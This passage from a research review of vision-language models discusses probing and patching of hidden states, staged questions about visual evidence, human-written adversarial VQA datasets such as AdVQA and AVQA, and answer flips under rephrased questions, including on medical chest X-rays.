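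Researchers can also look for a detail directly by training a probe on the encoder's output. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) did this for very simple tasks that VLMs often fail, such as deciding whether two circles overlap, and found that the encoder output of two open VLMs contained enough information to solve them. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for four open VLMs judging the slant of a textured surface. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) cites a finding by Fu and colleagues that VLMs do worse on vision-centred tasks than direct readouts of their own encoders.

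The answer depends on the task. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a probe on InstructBLIP's image features scored 98.0% on a set of object photographs, while the model's written answers scored 70.0%. The researchers attribute this gap to the language model, along with failures at counting and at recognising fine-grained categories. They attribute failures on spatial arrangement to the image encoder. That is hard to reconcile with the high spatial accuracy of VLMs that use CLIP's encoder, although the tests and models differ.

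A probe may also fail because it is too simple. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cautions that a poor result from its own probes, which worked on averaged image features, means that the probe recovered little information, not necessarily that the information was absent.

### Following a blue banana through the layers

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, make the most detailed case that models encode what an image shows and then give an answer that contradicts it. They tested ten open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on counterfactual images. They used 493 examples of an object in an unusual colour, such as a blue banana, and 727 in which the usual size relation between two objects was reversed.

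The language model in a VLM processes the image patches and the words of the question as one sequence of tokens, in several dozen layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every possible next word.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues first tracked which answer the model preferred at each layer. They applied the final conversion from hidden states to answer scores at earlier layers, as if the model had to answer at that point, and compared the scores for "blue" and "yellow". On average, the colour in the image began to score consistently higher between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. At the last layer, it scored higher in 58% to 96% of the colour examples.

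Next, they measured how strongly the models encoded the colour. They ran each question with the blue banana and with a yellow one, and calculated the distance between the hidden states before the point where "blue" usually took the lead. This distance was about the same whether models succeeded or failed. The average in successes divided by the average in failures ranged from 0.81 to 1.20 across the ten models. If models failed because they hadn't registered the colour, the distance should have been smaller in failures. Probes could also read the colour from early layers, and were about equally confident whether or not the model went on to fail.

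Then they tested whether these hidden states affect the answer. They saved all the states at one layer while the model processed the yellow banana, and used them to replace the states for the blue banana. In 60% to 84% of examples, the answer changed from the colour in the image to the usual colour. Replacing only the image tokens' states had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only the text tokens' states changed at most 2% of answers.

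The table gives the colour results for three model families.

| Model | Image's colour ahead at last layer (%) | Distance in successes ÷ distance in failures | Answers changed by replacing states (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 91 | 1.20 | 78 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 91 | 0.81 | 73 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 75 | 1.02 | 82 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 96 | 0.96 | 84 |
| InternVL2-8B | 58 | 0.96 | 63 |
| InternVL2-26B | 87 | 0.99 | 72 |

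Finally, they tried to correct the models by steering them, without retraining. They took the average difference between the hidden states for altered and ordinary images and added a multiple of it to every token's state while the model answered. In a variant, they used a second network to split the states into features, then strengthened the 50 most typical of altered images and weakened the 50 most typical of ordinary ones. With the best settings, accuracy on 293 held-out colour examples rose by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points across three models. In the model that improved most, steering corrected 14 wrong answers and spoiled 3 right ones.

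Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on the wording of the question. Across eight ways of asking for the colour, three of the smaller models favoured the same answer as with the original wording 93.9% of the time. InternVL2-26B was less stable, at 80%. The size results are much less reliable, because agreement was only 48% to 54%, close to chance, when the question changed from "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?" The models may have been reacting to a keyword instead of comparing the objects, so the argument depends mostly on the colour examples.

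### What replacing the states can show

The replacement experiment is good evidence that the models use information from the image, and that this information sits mostly in the image tokens. It does not show a prior overruling an image, because the answer "yellow" matches both the prior and the substituted image of a yellow banana. Each layer works from the output of the layer before it, so once all the states at one layer come from the substituted image, the rest of the computation is almost the same as if the model had been given that image from the start.

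Nooralahzadeh and colleagues stress that none of the 900 replacements changed an answer from the usual colour to the one in the image. But every substituted state came from an ordinary image, so there was little reason to expect such a change. A more direct test would start with an image of a blue banana that the model calls yellow, and replace the model's states with those from a run in which it correctly answered "blue". If the answer became "blue", the layer and tokens involved would help locate the failure.

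The comparison of successes and failures is more relevant but also has a weakness. It counts an example as a failure when "yellow" outscores "blue" at the last layer, but the model doesn't always write the higher-scoring colour. InternVL2-8B failed on 43% of the colour examples by this measure, yet before steering it gave the image's colour in 83.6% of its answers to the held-out examples. Many of its supposed failures were therefore probably correct answers. One likely reason is that the model wasn't about to write either colour, for instance because it was about to begin a sentence with "The".

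The same definition makes another of their findings less impressive. Across seven models, the average lead of "blue" over "yellow" at the last layer predicted the success rate well (a correlation of 0.847), while encoding strength did not. Since success means "blue" is ahead at the last layer, the definition almost guarantees a strong correlation with the size of its lead.

The small gains from steering fit either explanation. Steering worked best in early layers and did almost nothing for InternVL2 at the layer where "blue" usually became the leading answer. Adding the average difference between altered and ordinary images may either help a model resist its prior or strengthen a faint visual signal. This average direction also does not specify a particular colour, since the altered objects have many different colours.

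The colour of a whole object is also one of the easiest things to detect in a picture. These models usually got it right, whereas large commercial models almost never counted the extra leg in the counterfactual animal pictures of VLMBias. An encoder that registers a blue banana may therefore still miss a fifth leg.

### Information that a model has but does not use

A probe can extract information from a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't use it. Zhang tested for this with a matching task. One image contained a marked squiggle among others, and the model had to find its exact copy among four squiggles in a second image. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time, but a probe on the hidden state from which the model produces its answer was right 64% of the time.

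Zhang tested whether the model's answer depended on the signal the probe was reading by removing that signal in some runs and making it two or four times as strong in others. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The probe could read the right answer at the place where the model answers, but the signal it read had no detectable effect on what the model wrote.

On photographs, the information was lost earlier. The models had to match corresponding parts of two different objects, such as the same ear on two cats. In three models, readouts from the relevant image regions were 14 to 26 points more accurate than a probe at the answer position, so the information was present in the image tokens but mostly did not reach the position where the model answers. Zhang then trained only a small set of attention heads, the components through which one token draws on others, and accuracy rose by 25 to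 28 points. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because a tiny change to the language model let it answer correctly using visual information that was already there.

The language model may also lose visual information in its later layers. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the information needed to separate an image into its objects built up over the first two thirds of the layers and then dropped steeply. A detail can therefore survive the encoder and still be lost before the model answers, even when no prior overrides it.

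Names may affect how a model uses a shape it has encoded. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that VLMs match shapes much better when the shapes have names, even though probes find enough information to match unnamed shapes too. Teaching the models made-up names closed much of the gap. Zhang agrees that names improve the model's accuracy but found that they improve the probe's accuracy by about as much, so the difference between the two hardly changes.

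A probe's success can also reflect a model's prior rather than perception. Liao, Shen and Cao (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, tested fourteen models on spatial questions, then repeated the tests with a grey blank in place of each image. Information about left and right depended on the image. For above and below, the probe's success and the apparent benefit of steering came from a default answer that did not depend on the image. For depth, the models used information from the image but reversed it, and scored below chance.

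This problem does not explain the blue-banana distances, which compare two images under the same question. It is a greater concern for the colour probes, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge may have read features that only correlate with the colour.

### Asking about the evidence in stages

Another approach is to ask the model about the evidence in words. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture and a caption with one word missing. In their main example, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach." Without the picture, a model may well choose "volleyball".

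They divided the task into four stages:

1. Identify the evidence: "Is soccer being played in the image?"
2. Identify the relations: "Are the women playing soccer?" and "Are the men playing volleyball?"
3. Reject misleading cues: "Are the women playing volleyball?" and "Are the men playing soccer?"
4. Complete the original caption.

Fang and colleagues use the stages for diagnosis and do not claim that models work through them internally. They compared cases in which the model chose a wrong word without the image. After seeing the image, the model kept that word in biased cases and corrected it in unbiased cases. The table shows performance in per cent, with biased cases before the slash and unbiased cases after it.

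| Model | Identify evidence | Identify relations | Reject misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9 / 98.7 | 87.5 / 94.4 | 16.1 / 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1 / 78.2 | 74.4 / 89.4 | 25.6 / 57.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4 / 93.9 | 88.6 / 95.8 | 25.0 / 52.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8 / 95.4 | 83.8 / 97.5 | 29.7 / 61.1 |
| Average gap | 9.8 | 10.7 | 33.7 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that rejecting misleading cues is a critical stage in how language bias emerges. The gap at that stage is large, but partly because of how they chose the cases. A model that has just written that the women are playing volleyball will tend to say "yes" when asked whether they are.

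The correct answers are also "yes" throughout the first two stages and "no" throughout the third, so a model that tends to agree with any statement will score well on identifying evidence and poorly on rejecting cues. Gemma agrees both that the women are playing soccer and that they are playing volleyball, so its answers don't show that it perceived who is playing what. High scores on the first two stages are therefore weak evidence that a model perceived the scene correctly.

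Cases where a model passed all three stages are more informative, because the model had to give both "yes" and "no" answers. In these cases, the models completed the caption correctly about 90% to 98% of the time. A very strong prior lowered accuracy in all five models that Fang and colleagues tested, but only by 1.8 to 7.8 points. Models sometimes describe the evidence correctly and then answer against it, but they seldom do so on this task.

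Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing the picture. When they changed a caption about a girl smelling a mushroom from "holding up to her __" to "holding in front of her __", the text-only preference for "nose" over the reference answer fell from 99.8% to 14.8%, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to "face". They collected 100 such pairs for each model, but selected them for a weaker prior and correct answers in the first three stages. As they say, the pairs show that these changes can happen but not how often, and the new wording may have affected the answer in other ways.

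### Weak evidence and strong priors

The same wrong answer can result partly from visual detail the encoder loses and partly from a prior that outweighs the detail that remains. Suppose a model's prior favours four legs over five by 99 to 1, and a blurry impression of the image favours five over four by 20 to 1. Together they favour four by about 5 to 1. If the encoder gave a clearer signal, favouring five by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds would favour five by about 10 to 1. A weak enough prior would also correct the error.

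NaturalBench's debiased scoring is consistent with this explanation. It often showed that an image had shifted a model's probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough to overcome the model's prior. A probe would also succeed in such cases, because it doesn't have to overcome that prior.

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models, because researchers need access to a model's hidden states to probe or replace them. With commercial models, outside researchers mostly have to rely on behaviour. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on finished board games. Each model saw the same boards under the normal rules and under reversed rules, where, for example, three in a row loses at tic-tac-toe. Accuracy averaged 67.1% under the normal rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones, where guessing would score 50%.

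The boards were identical, so poorer vision cannot explain the drop. It also appeared when Alam described the boards in text, which suggests that the models' trouble was with applying an unfamiliar rule, not with using what they saw. GPT-5.2 dropped from 88.0% to 76.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better under the reversed rules.

In a test closer to the five-legged dog example, Alam turned the VLMBias pictures upside down and asked the models to report the legs as "ITEMs". Neither change adds visual detail, but together they raised average accuracy on the animals from 3.6% to 22.2%. So for some of these pictures, the models could extract enough to count the legs but had not done so when the animal looked familiar. Most answers were still wrong, and this test cannot show whether the encoder had lost the information about the extra leg in those cases.

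## Questions written to make a model fail

A human-adversarial question is one that a person wrote while trying to make a particular model answer wrongly. Someone who sees a photograph of a cat wearing a tie might first ask whether the cat looks happy. If the model answers correctly, they might ask how many cartoon drawings are on the tie, and keep asking questions until the model makes a mistake.

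Balanced pairs and counterfactual images test whether a model relies on language priors, a weakness researchers already suspect. People who question a live model don't need a theory about why it fails, so they can also find weaknesses nobody had thought to test for.

### Other tests called adversarial

Researchers also use "adversarial" for tests that don't involve writing new questions, including some that alter the image. A program may add pixel noise that is invisible to people but changes the model's answer. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes attacks on images from five VQA datasets, including VQA v2.

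Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, trained a program to move objects around in computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, rather than altering pixels directly. The program earned a reward when a model changed its answer, and a separate check rejected any move that changed the correct answer. They report that the program easily fooled models that had performed at human level on the original scenes.

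Other tests collect questions that happen to be hard. *NaturalBench* describes its samples as adversarial, although ChatGPT wrote the questions without targeting any VQA model. *Inverse Visual Question Answering* (2018) presents 282 questions drawn from the mistakes of four models. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge and was not one of the four, also did poorly on them.

A program can also reword an existing question in the hope that the model changes its answer.

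### How people wrote AdVQA

In 2018, people were already writing questions to make text-only systems fail. For *Trick Me If You Can*, 115 people wrote 1,213 such quiz questions. Experienced quiz players tried sixty of them and found them, on average, slightly easier than ordinary ones.

Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, applied the method to images and called their dataset AdVQA. It uses photographs from COCO, as VQA v2 does. Collecting a question takes three steps:

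1. A paid worker sees a photograph and types a question. MoViE+MCAN, the model that won the 2020 VQA Challenge, answers at once, and the worker judges whether the answer is wrong. The worker can stop after fooling the model or after ten tries, and may skip the photograph after three.
2. Two other workers check that the model's answer is wrong and that the question is valid. A third breaks ties. For a valid question, the image must be both necessary and sufficient. "What is the capital of USA?" doesn't need an image, and "What is the person doing?" has no clear answer if several people are doing different things.
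3. Ten people answer the question, so that the usual VQA accuracy rule can score other models on it.

Workers asked 75,669 questions and claimed to have fooled the model with 43.7% of them. The checks confirmed 28,522 successes, or 37.7% of all questions. Workers needed about five tries and nearly four minutes on average for each success. The totals work out to only 2.7 questions per success, so the count of 75,669 may leave out some attempts.

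These figures come from the June 2021 preprint. For the version published later that year, Sheng and colleagues collected 208,932 questions, confirmed that 36.2% of them made the model fail, and kept a random selection of 46,807.

### A model scored on its own mistakes

The table shows VQA accuracy in per cent on the test questions of both versions. The VQA v2 scores are from the preprint.

| | VQA v2 | AdVQA, preprint | AdVQA, published |
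|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 91.2 | 89.0 |
| MoViE+MCAN, the model in the loop | 73.6 | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained with another seed | 71.4 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| VisualBERT | 70.4 | 28.7 | 32.0 |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.7 | 33.5 | 36.6 |
| BERT, a text-only model | 39.5 | 26.9 | 30.2 |
| Most common answer for each question type | – | 27.4 | 31.9 |

AdVQA contains only questions that the model in the loop got wrong, so that model's score of 10.3% does not measure its general ability. A model that is right 95% of the time would also score close to zero on a set made up of its own mistakes. The score is above zero because the VQA rule gives credit whenever some of the ten annotators agree with the model. On questions where all ten gave the same answer, the model scored 0.1%.

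The success rate of 37.7% is a better guide to general ability because it also counts the questions the model answered correctly. The model already scored about 26 points below the maximum on VQA v2, where nobody was trying to fool it. People who were trying to fool it therefore raised its error rate by only about 11 points. This comparison is rough because exact matching rejects some answers that a human judge would accept, and the success rate also depends on the workers' skill and patience.

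The second copy of MoViE+MCAN differs from the first only in its seed, which sets the random choices made in training. The two copies are about 2 points apart on VQA v2 but 16 points apart on AdVQA. Sheng and colleagues infer that the workers had partly adapted to the quirks of one trained copy. They say the gap may also exist because they used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the best version of every model except the one in the loop. That may have helped the other models a little, but the model in the loop would have scored close to zero in any case.

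However, other models share most of these failures. The second copy scored 26.6% on AdVQA. It would have scored about 71% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first copy's and AdVQA questions were otherwise like those in VQA v2. Models with quite different designs did about as badly as the second copy.

The other models' scores on different types of question suggest that the image was of some use to them, even though BERT scored 26.9% without it. On questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, BERT scored 9.3%, the second copy of MoViE+MCAN 14.6% and VisualBERT 17.7%. BERT made up the difference on yes/no questions, where it scored 67.6%, compared with 52.7% and 55.5% for the other two.

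The way the questions were selected probably explains part of BERT's lead on yes/no questions. The correct answer to each of them is the opposite of the answer the model in the loop gave, so any model that tends to match its answers will score lower. Models trained on the same images and questions presumably match its answers more often than a model that never sees an image. AdVQA therefore shows that these models shared many weaknesses, but it understates how much they gained from the images.

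The human score shows that the questions are answerable, which matters because models can also fail on questions that are just badly written. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a measure that checks whether people outperform models, and applies it to a text-only dataset also called ADVQA. On the visual AdVQA, people outperformed models by a wide margin in 2021. They even scored higher on it than on VQA v2, perhaps because its questions are more specific and several people had already checked them.

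### Counting and reading

Many AdVQA questions require a model to count or read. The answer is a number for 42% of the questions in the preprint's test set, compared with 12% in VQA v2's. A text-recognition program found the answer written in the image for 15.4% of the validation questions in the preprint and 11.1% in the published version. M4C, which uses the output of such a program, scored higher on AdVQA than any other model, even though most of the others beat it on VQA v2.

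The different mix of questions explains only a little of the drop from VQA v2, because the questions are also harder within each type. If AdVQA had the same shares of yes/no, number and other questions as VQA v2, and accuracy on each type stayed the same, the second copy of MoViE+MCAN would still score only about 32%. These classifiers also had to choose from a fixed list of answers, and a typical list from VQA v2 contained the right answer to only 77.2% of the preprint's validation questions.

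Training a model to withstand altered inputs did not help it answer questions people wrote to make a model fail. The larger version of VILLA, which was trained with small changes to its inputs, scored 25.8%, while UNITER, a similar model without that training, scored 26.9%.

### Attacking retrained models

In *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) built a similar dataset, AVQA, at about the same time. They wanted to avoid questions that exploit a single model and to learn whether models become harder to fool after training on their failures.

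| | AdVQA, preprint | AVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | MoViE+MCAN | LXMERT or one of two sizes of UNITER, drawn at random for each question |
| Rounds | one | three, with retraining in between |
| Images | COCO photographs | pictures from the web, users' posts and films |
| Tries before a worker can give up | 10 | 5 |
| Average number of tries | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Confirmed success rate | 37.7% | 38.1% |
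| Questions | 28,522, all failures | 243,000, including some that the models got right |

Every test question in AVQA also drew a wrong answer from a model, but only one of the three models had to get it wrong. After training on ordinary data, these models scored between 18.8% and 20.6% on the test set. BUTD, an older model that workers never attacked, scored 19.7%, so the workers had mostly found weaknesses that the models share. As with AdVQA, including the image hardly helped. The smaller UNITER model scored 17.9%, 18.6% and 20.2% on the three rounds with images, and 17.8%, 17.0% and 21.3% without them.

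Retraining did not make the models noticeably harder to fool. The confirmed success rate rose from 35.2% in the first round to 49.0% in the second, even though the models had since been trained on the first round's questions. Li and colleagues suspect that the workers learned to find weaknesses faster than the models learned to overcome them. The rate fell to 34.4% in the third round, but the images had also changed, so retraining may not explain the drop.

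After training on the first two rounds, the smaller UNITER model gained 5 to 7 points on their test questions but lost about 1.4 points on those of the third round. This difference is again partly a selection effect. Workers had chosen the third-round questions because models with exactly this training got them wrong, so the model was bound to score low on them. The success rates are better evidence of whether retraining helps with new questions, since they also count failed attacks.

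In a sample of 900 questions, about 30% involved counting, 21% common sense and 15% reading text. The share of questions about relations between objects rose from 8% in the first round to 28% in the third. This variety of questions is one advantage of letting people choose what to ask.

Li and colleagues also compared the workers with three programs that reword questions. Two of the programs succeeded on 1.4% and 11.6% of questions. The third succeeded on 88.6%, but it attacked only questions of more than ten words, about one in twenty. Some rewordings also changed the correct answer or used a synonym that didn't fit the picture, as with "window" and "skylights". The comparison somewhat favored the workers, because they could ask harder questions, while the programs had to keep to existing ones, most of which the model could answer.

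Both research groups recommend reporting scores on VQA v2 as well. Li and colleagues describe their dataset as a complement to ordinary questions, not a replacement.

### Newer models and newer questions

Models have improved on AdVQA since 2021, but they still do much better on ordinary questions. In 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B scored 49.8% on 10,000 AdVQA questions, against 86.3% on VQA v2. The best of the other fine-tuning methods they tried reached only 51.0% on AdVQA. The number of questions matches the size of the published validation set, on which M4C had scored 36.9% and people 88.5%.

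Annotators wrote the AdVQA questions to fool MoViE+MCAN, not PaliGemma, which is a different kind of model, so the selection effect should be weaker for PaliGemma. Its score may still understate what VLMs can do with these photographs, because it received images only 224 pixels wide, which probably made many signs and clock faces unreadable. There appear to be no published AdVQA scores for the largest commercial models of 2026, and PaliGemma's result is a poor guide to how they would score.

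Researchers still write questions to make current models fail. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about images, required question writers to run each question through four models and check that at least one frontier model got it wrong. The writers could also ask a language model such as GPT-5 for facts about the image or for better wording. *AUDITA* (2026) extends the approach to questions about sound recordings.

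Requiring only one of several models to fail weakens the selection effect but does not remove it. If four models each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, at least one of them will fail on 59% of the questions. On those questions, each of the four will be right only 66% of the time, while a fifth model with unrelated mistakes will still be right 80% of the time. The fifth model would rank first, although it is no better than the others. Real models share many mistakes, so its advantage would be smaller in practice.

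Some recent benchmarks use "adversarial" for misleading questions in general. *VLM@school* (2025), which tests VLMs on German middle-school subjects, includes such questions. Models scored between 0% and 64% on them, compared with 9% to 54% on the whole benchmark, and the models' ranking changed considerably. For *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote questions that assume the picture contains an object that is missing from it. A language model can produce many such questions cheaply, but these questions test only the weakness described in its instructions.

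## Rephrased questions

People ask the same question in different ways. One doctor looking at a chest X-ray may ask "Is there a pneumothorax?" and another may ask "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" The two questions mean the same thing, so a model that answers "no" to one and "yes" to the other must have answered one of them wrong. A flip is a change in a model's answer when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Researchers can find flips by comparing the model's answers, without needing harder questions like those in AdVQA or even knowing the right answers.

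A rewording preserves the meaning if the correct answer stays the same for every possible image. "Is the dog lying down?" and "Is the dog asleep?" are different questions, even though they have the same answer for many photographs. Negations and antonyms should change the answer. If the animal on the left has longer fur, "left" is the correct answer to "Which animal has longer fur?" but not to "Which animal has shorter fur?" A model that gives the same answer to both is wrong on one of them, so the unchanged answer should not count as stability.

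Researchers have two ways of counting flips, where a model changes its answer when a question is reworded. If a question has four rewordings and the model changes its answer for one of them, the question-level flip rate counts the whole question as a flip, while the pair-level rate compares each rewording with the original and counts one flip in four. Adding rewordings can raise the question-level rate but not lower it, so flip rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

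### The consensus score

Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, introduced VQA-Rephrasings, the first large dataset of rephrased visual questions. They took 40,504 questions from the VQA v2 validation set, one per image, and had people write three rewordings of each. For example, "How many parking meters do you see?" became "What is the quantity of parking meters present?" Other workers rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings for bad grammar or a different meaning, and these were rewritten.

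The writers saw the correct answer and had to keep it the same, but a rewording can do this and still change what the question means. One rewording of "Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats?" is "Are there more yachts or fishing boats?" The two questions may have the same answer for that photograph but different answers for another harbour.

Shah and colleagues score models with a consensus score, CS(k). For a question with several wordings,

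CS(k) = subsets of k wordings with every answer correct / all subsets of k wordings

An answer counts as correct if at least one of the ten annotators gave it. If a model answers three of four wordings correctly, the scores are:

| k | Subsets of k wordings | Subsets with every answer correct | CS(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

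CS(1) is the chance of a correct answer when the questioner picks a wording at random. CS(4) measures the adversarial case, in which the questioner knows how the model will respond and picks the worst of four wordings. The model therefore earns the point only if it answers all four correctly. The real worst case is harsher, because most questions can be worded in more than four ways.

The table shows average scores, in per cent, from *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*. BUTD won the 2017 VQA Challenge, and an ensemble of Pythia models won in 2018.

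| Model | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 56.68 | 43.63 | 38.94 | 32.76 |
| BUTD | 60.55 | 46.96 | 40.54 | 34.47 |
| Pythia | 63.43 | 52.03 | 45.94 | 39.49 |
| BAN | 64.88 | 53.08 | 47.45 | 39.87 |
| BAN, trained for consistency | 65.77 | 56.94 | 51.76 | 48.18 |

BAN's accuracy is 25 points lower on the worst wording of each question than on an average wording. If its errors on the four wordings were independent, CS(4) would be only 17.7% (0.6488 to the fourth power). The actual score is higher, so BAN tends to fail on the same questions regardless of wording.

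The published scores cannot all be exact. For MUTAN, Pythia and BAN, the drop from CS(3) to CS(4) is larger than the drop from CS(2) to CS(3), which is impossible under the definition of CS. The gaps between scores are therefore best read as approximate.

These models also became less accurate on average when the wording changed. BAN's VQA accuracy fell from 64.97% on the original questions to 55.87% on the rewordings, perhaps because it had trained only on questions in the original style.

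To make models more consistent, Shah and colleagues trained a second network to write a new question from the image and the model's answer. The model then had to give the original correct answer to the new question too. A filter discarded new questions that seemed to differ in meaning from the original. Without the filter, BUTD's accuracy on the VQA v2 validation set fell from 65.05% to 60.84%. With it, accuracy rose slightly, and BAN's CS(4) rose by about 8 points. *Contrast and Classify* (2021) proposed another training method, which raised the consensus score by 1.63% over an improved baseline.

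### Stable accuracy with unstable answers

Average accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, tested four models on multiple-choice questions about pathology slides, which are scans of tissue samples. The models were the pathology assistant SlideChat, the general-purpose VLMs Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and a text-only Qwen3 model. Paraphrasing the questions did not detectably change any model's accuracy, but 8% to 23% of the answers changed.

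This is possible because some wrong answers become right while some right answers become wrong:

change in accuracy = share that become right − share that become wrong

flip rate = share that become right + share that become wrong + share that change from one wrong answer to another

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. After the questions are reworded, 8 right answers become wrong, 8 wrong answers become right, and 4 wrong answers change to other wrong answers. Accuracy is still 60%, but 20 answers have changed and the model was right both times on only 52 questions.

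Changing the text around the question also affected the models' results. SlideChat, the most stable of the four models, still changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence introducing the question varied. Adding one line that gave Qwen3-VL a persona changed its accuracy significantly.

Many studies report only total scores after rewording, which don't show how many individual answers changed. In *OpenView* (2025), a benchmark of questions about what lies outside the picture, a language model rephrased every question. GPT-5's overall scores changed by little more than a point and GPT-4o's by less than three. In *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), paraphrasing raised the total score of one open model and lowered that of another. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of text-only language models, avoids the limits of total scores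 by also reporting how often a model answers every paraphrase of a question correctly.

### Rewordings compared with reversals

In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite questions and compared rewordings with changes that should alter the answer. They tested 22 open VLMs on seven datasets, six of which ask the model to choose between two images placed side by side.

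Consistency here means giving the same answer when a question is reworded and a different answer when its meaning is reversed. Schmalfuss and colleagues rescaled it so that 1 is perfect and 0 matches random guessing, similar to the corrected scores for blind accuracy. The table shows the averages.

| Change | Example | Should the answer change? | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | State which animal has longer fur. | no | 0.78 |
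| Fewer words | Which fur is longer? | no | 0.73 |
| More words | In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur? | no | 0.63 |
| Negation | Which animal has not longer fur? | yes | 0.35 |
| "More" to "less" | Which animal has less long fur? | yes | 0.24 |
| Antonym | Which animal has shorter fur? | yes | 0.09 |

The models handled antonyms worst. On a two-option question, a score of 0.09 means the model changes its answer only about 55% of the time when it should always change it. Among the rewordings, longer questions changed the models' answers most often. A score of 0.63 on such a two-option question means the answer stays the same about 82% of the time.

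Misunderstood words may not be the only reason for the low scores on antonyms. On a dataset about depth, the models usually kept their answer when an instruction replaced the question, with a consistency of 0.79. With antonyms, consistency was −0.34, so the models gave the same answer to opposite questions about two thirds of the time. A model that cannot judge depth and always says "left" would show the same pattern, because its answer would never change, whether the question was reworded or reversed.

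The results for changes to the images were similar. Blurring the images hardly affected consistency (0.79), but consistency fell to 0.00 when Schmalfuss and colleagues replaced the correct image with one that made the other side correct.

Larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones from the same family. InternVL2's average score across all the changes rose from 0.31 with 1 billion parameters to 0.71 with 40 billion. Differences between families were also large, and Schmalfuss and colleagues suspect that training data quality matters.

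### Flip rates on chest X-rays

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) is a much larger medical test, with 92,856 rewordings of 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and GPT-5-mini kept only those that would have the same yes/no answer as the original for any chest X-ray. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-5-mini's decision in 458 of 500 cases.

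The table gives flip rates in per cent for the three sources: MIMIC-CXR (US), PadChest (Spain) and VinDr-CXR (Vietnam). Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned the models in the first two rows from MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM from Google.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | 3.3 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | 4.2 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
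| MedGemma-4B | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9 | – | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| CheXOne | 13.3 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| RadFM | 36.8 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-5-mini (500 hardest questions) | 19.3 | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (500 hardest questions) | 22.8 | – | – |

The last two rows are not comparable with the others. Sadanandan and Behzadan chose the 500 hardest questions because many models flipped on them, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on the whole benchmark.

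GPT-5-mini's result on PadChest also shows that stable answers can be wrong. The model changed its answer on only 8.7% of the rewordings, but its accuracy was 5.6%. Accuracy this far below chance on yes/no questions suggests that most correct answers were "yes" and that the model nearly always answered "no", though an error in the evaluation could also explain it.

Replacing a word with a synonym flipped the model's answer 6% to 8% of the time, and changing the sentence structure flipped it 10% to 15% of the time. Changes such as "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" flipped it most often, 25% to 35% of the time.

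Some of those flips may be reasonable. If an X-ray has a faint shadow, a careful radiologist might say there is a sign of a mass but not that there is a mass. Automatic rewording can also change the meaning outright. In *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, researchers checked 50 paraphrases from each of three language models and judged 62%, 78% and 96% of them equivalent to the originals. Even at 96%, about 15% of questions with four paraphrases would have at least one that changed the meaning. PSF-Med's filter should remove many such errors, but Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that formal human checks would strengthen it.

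### General-purpose models

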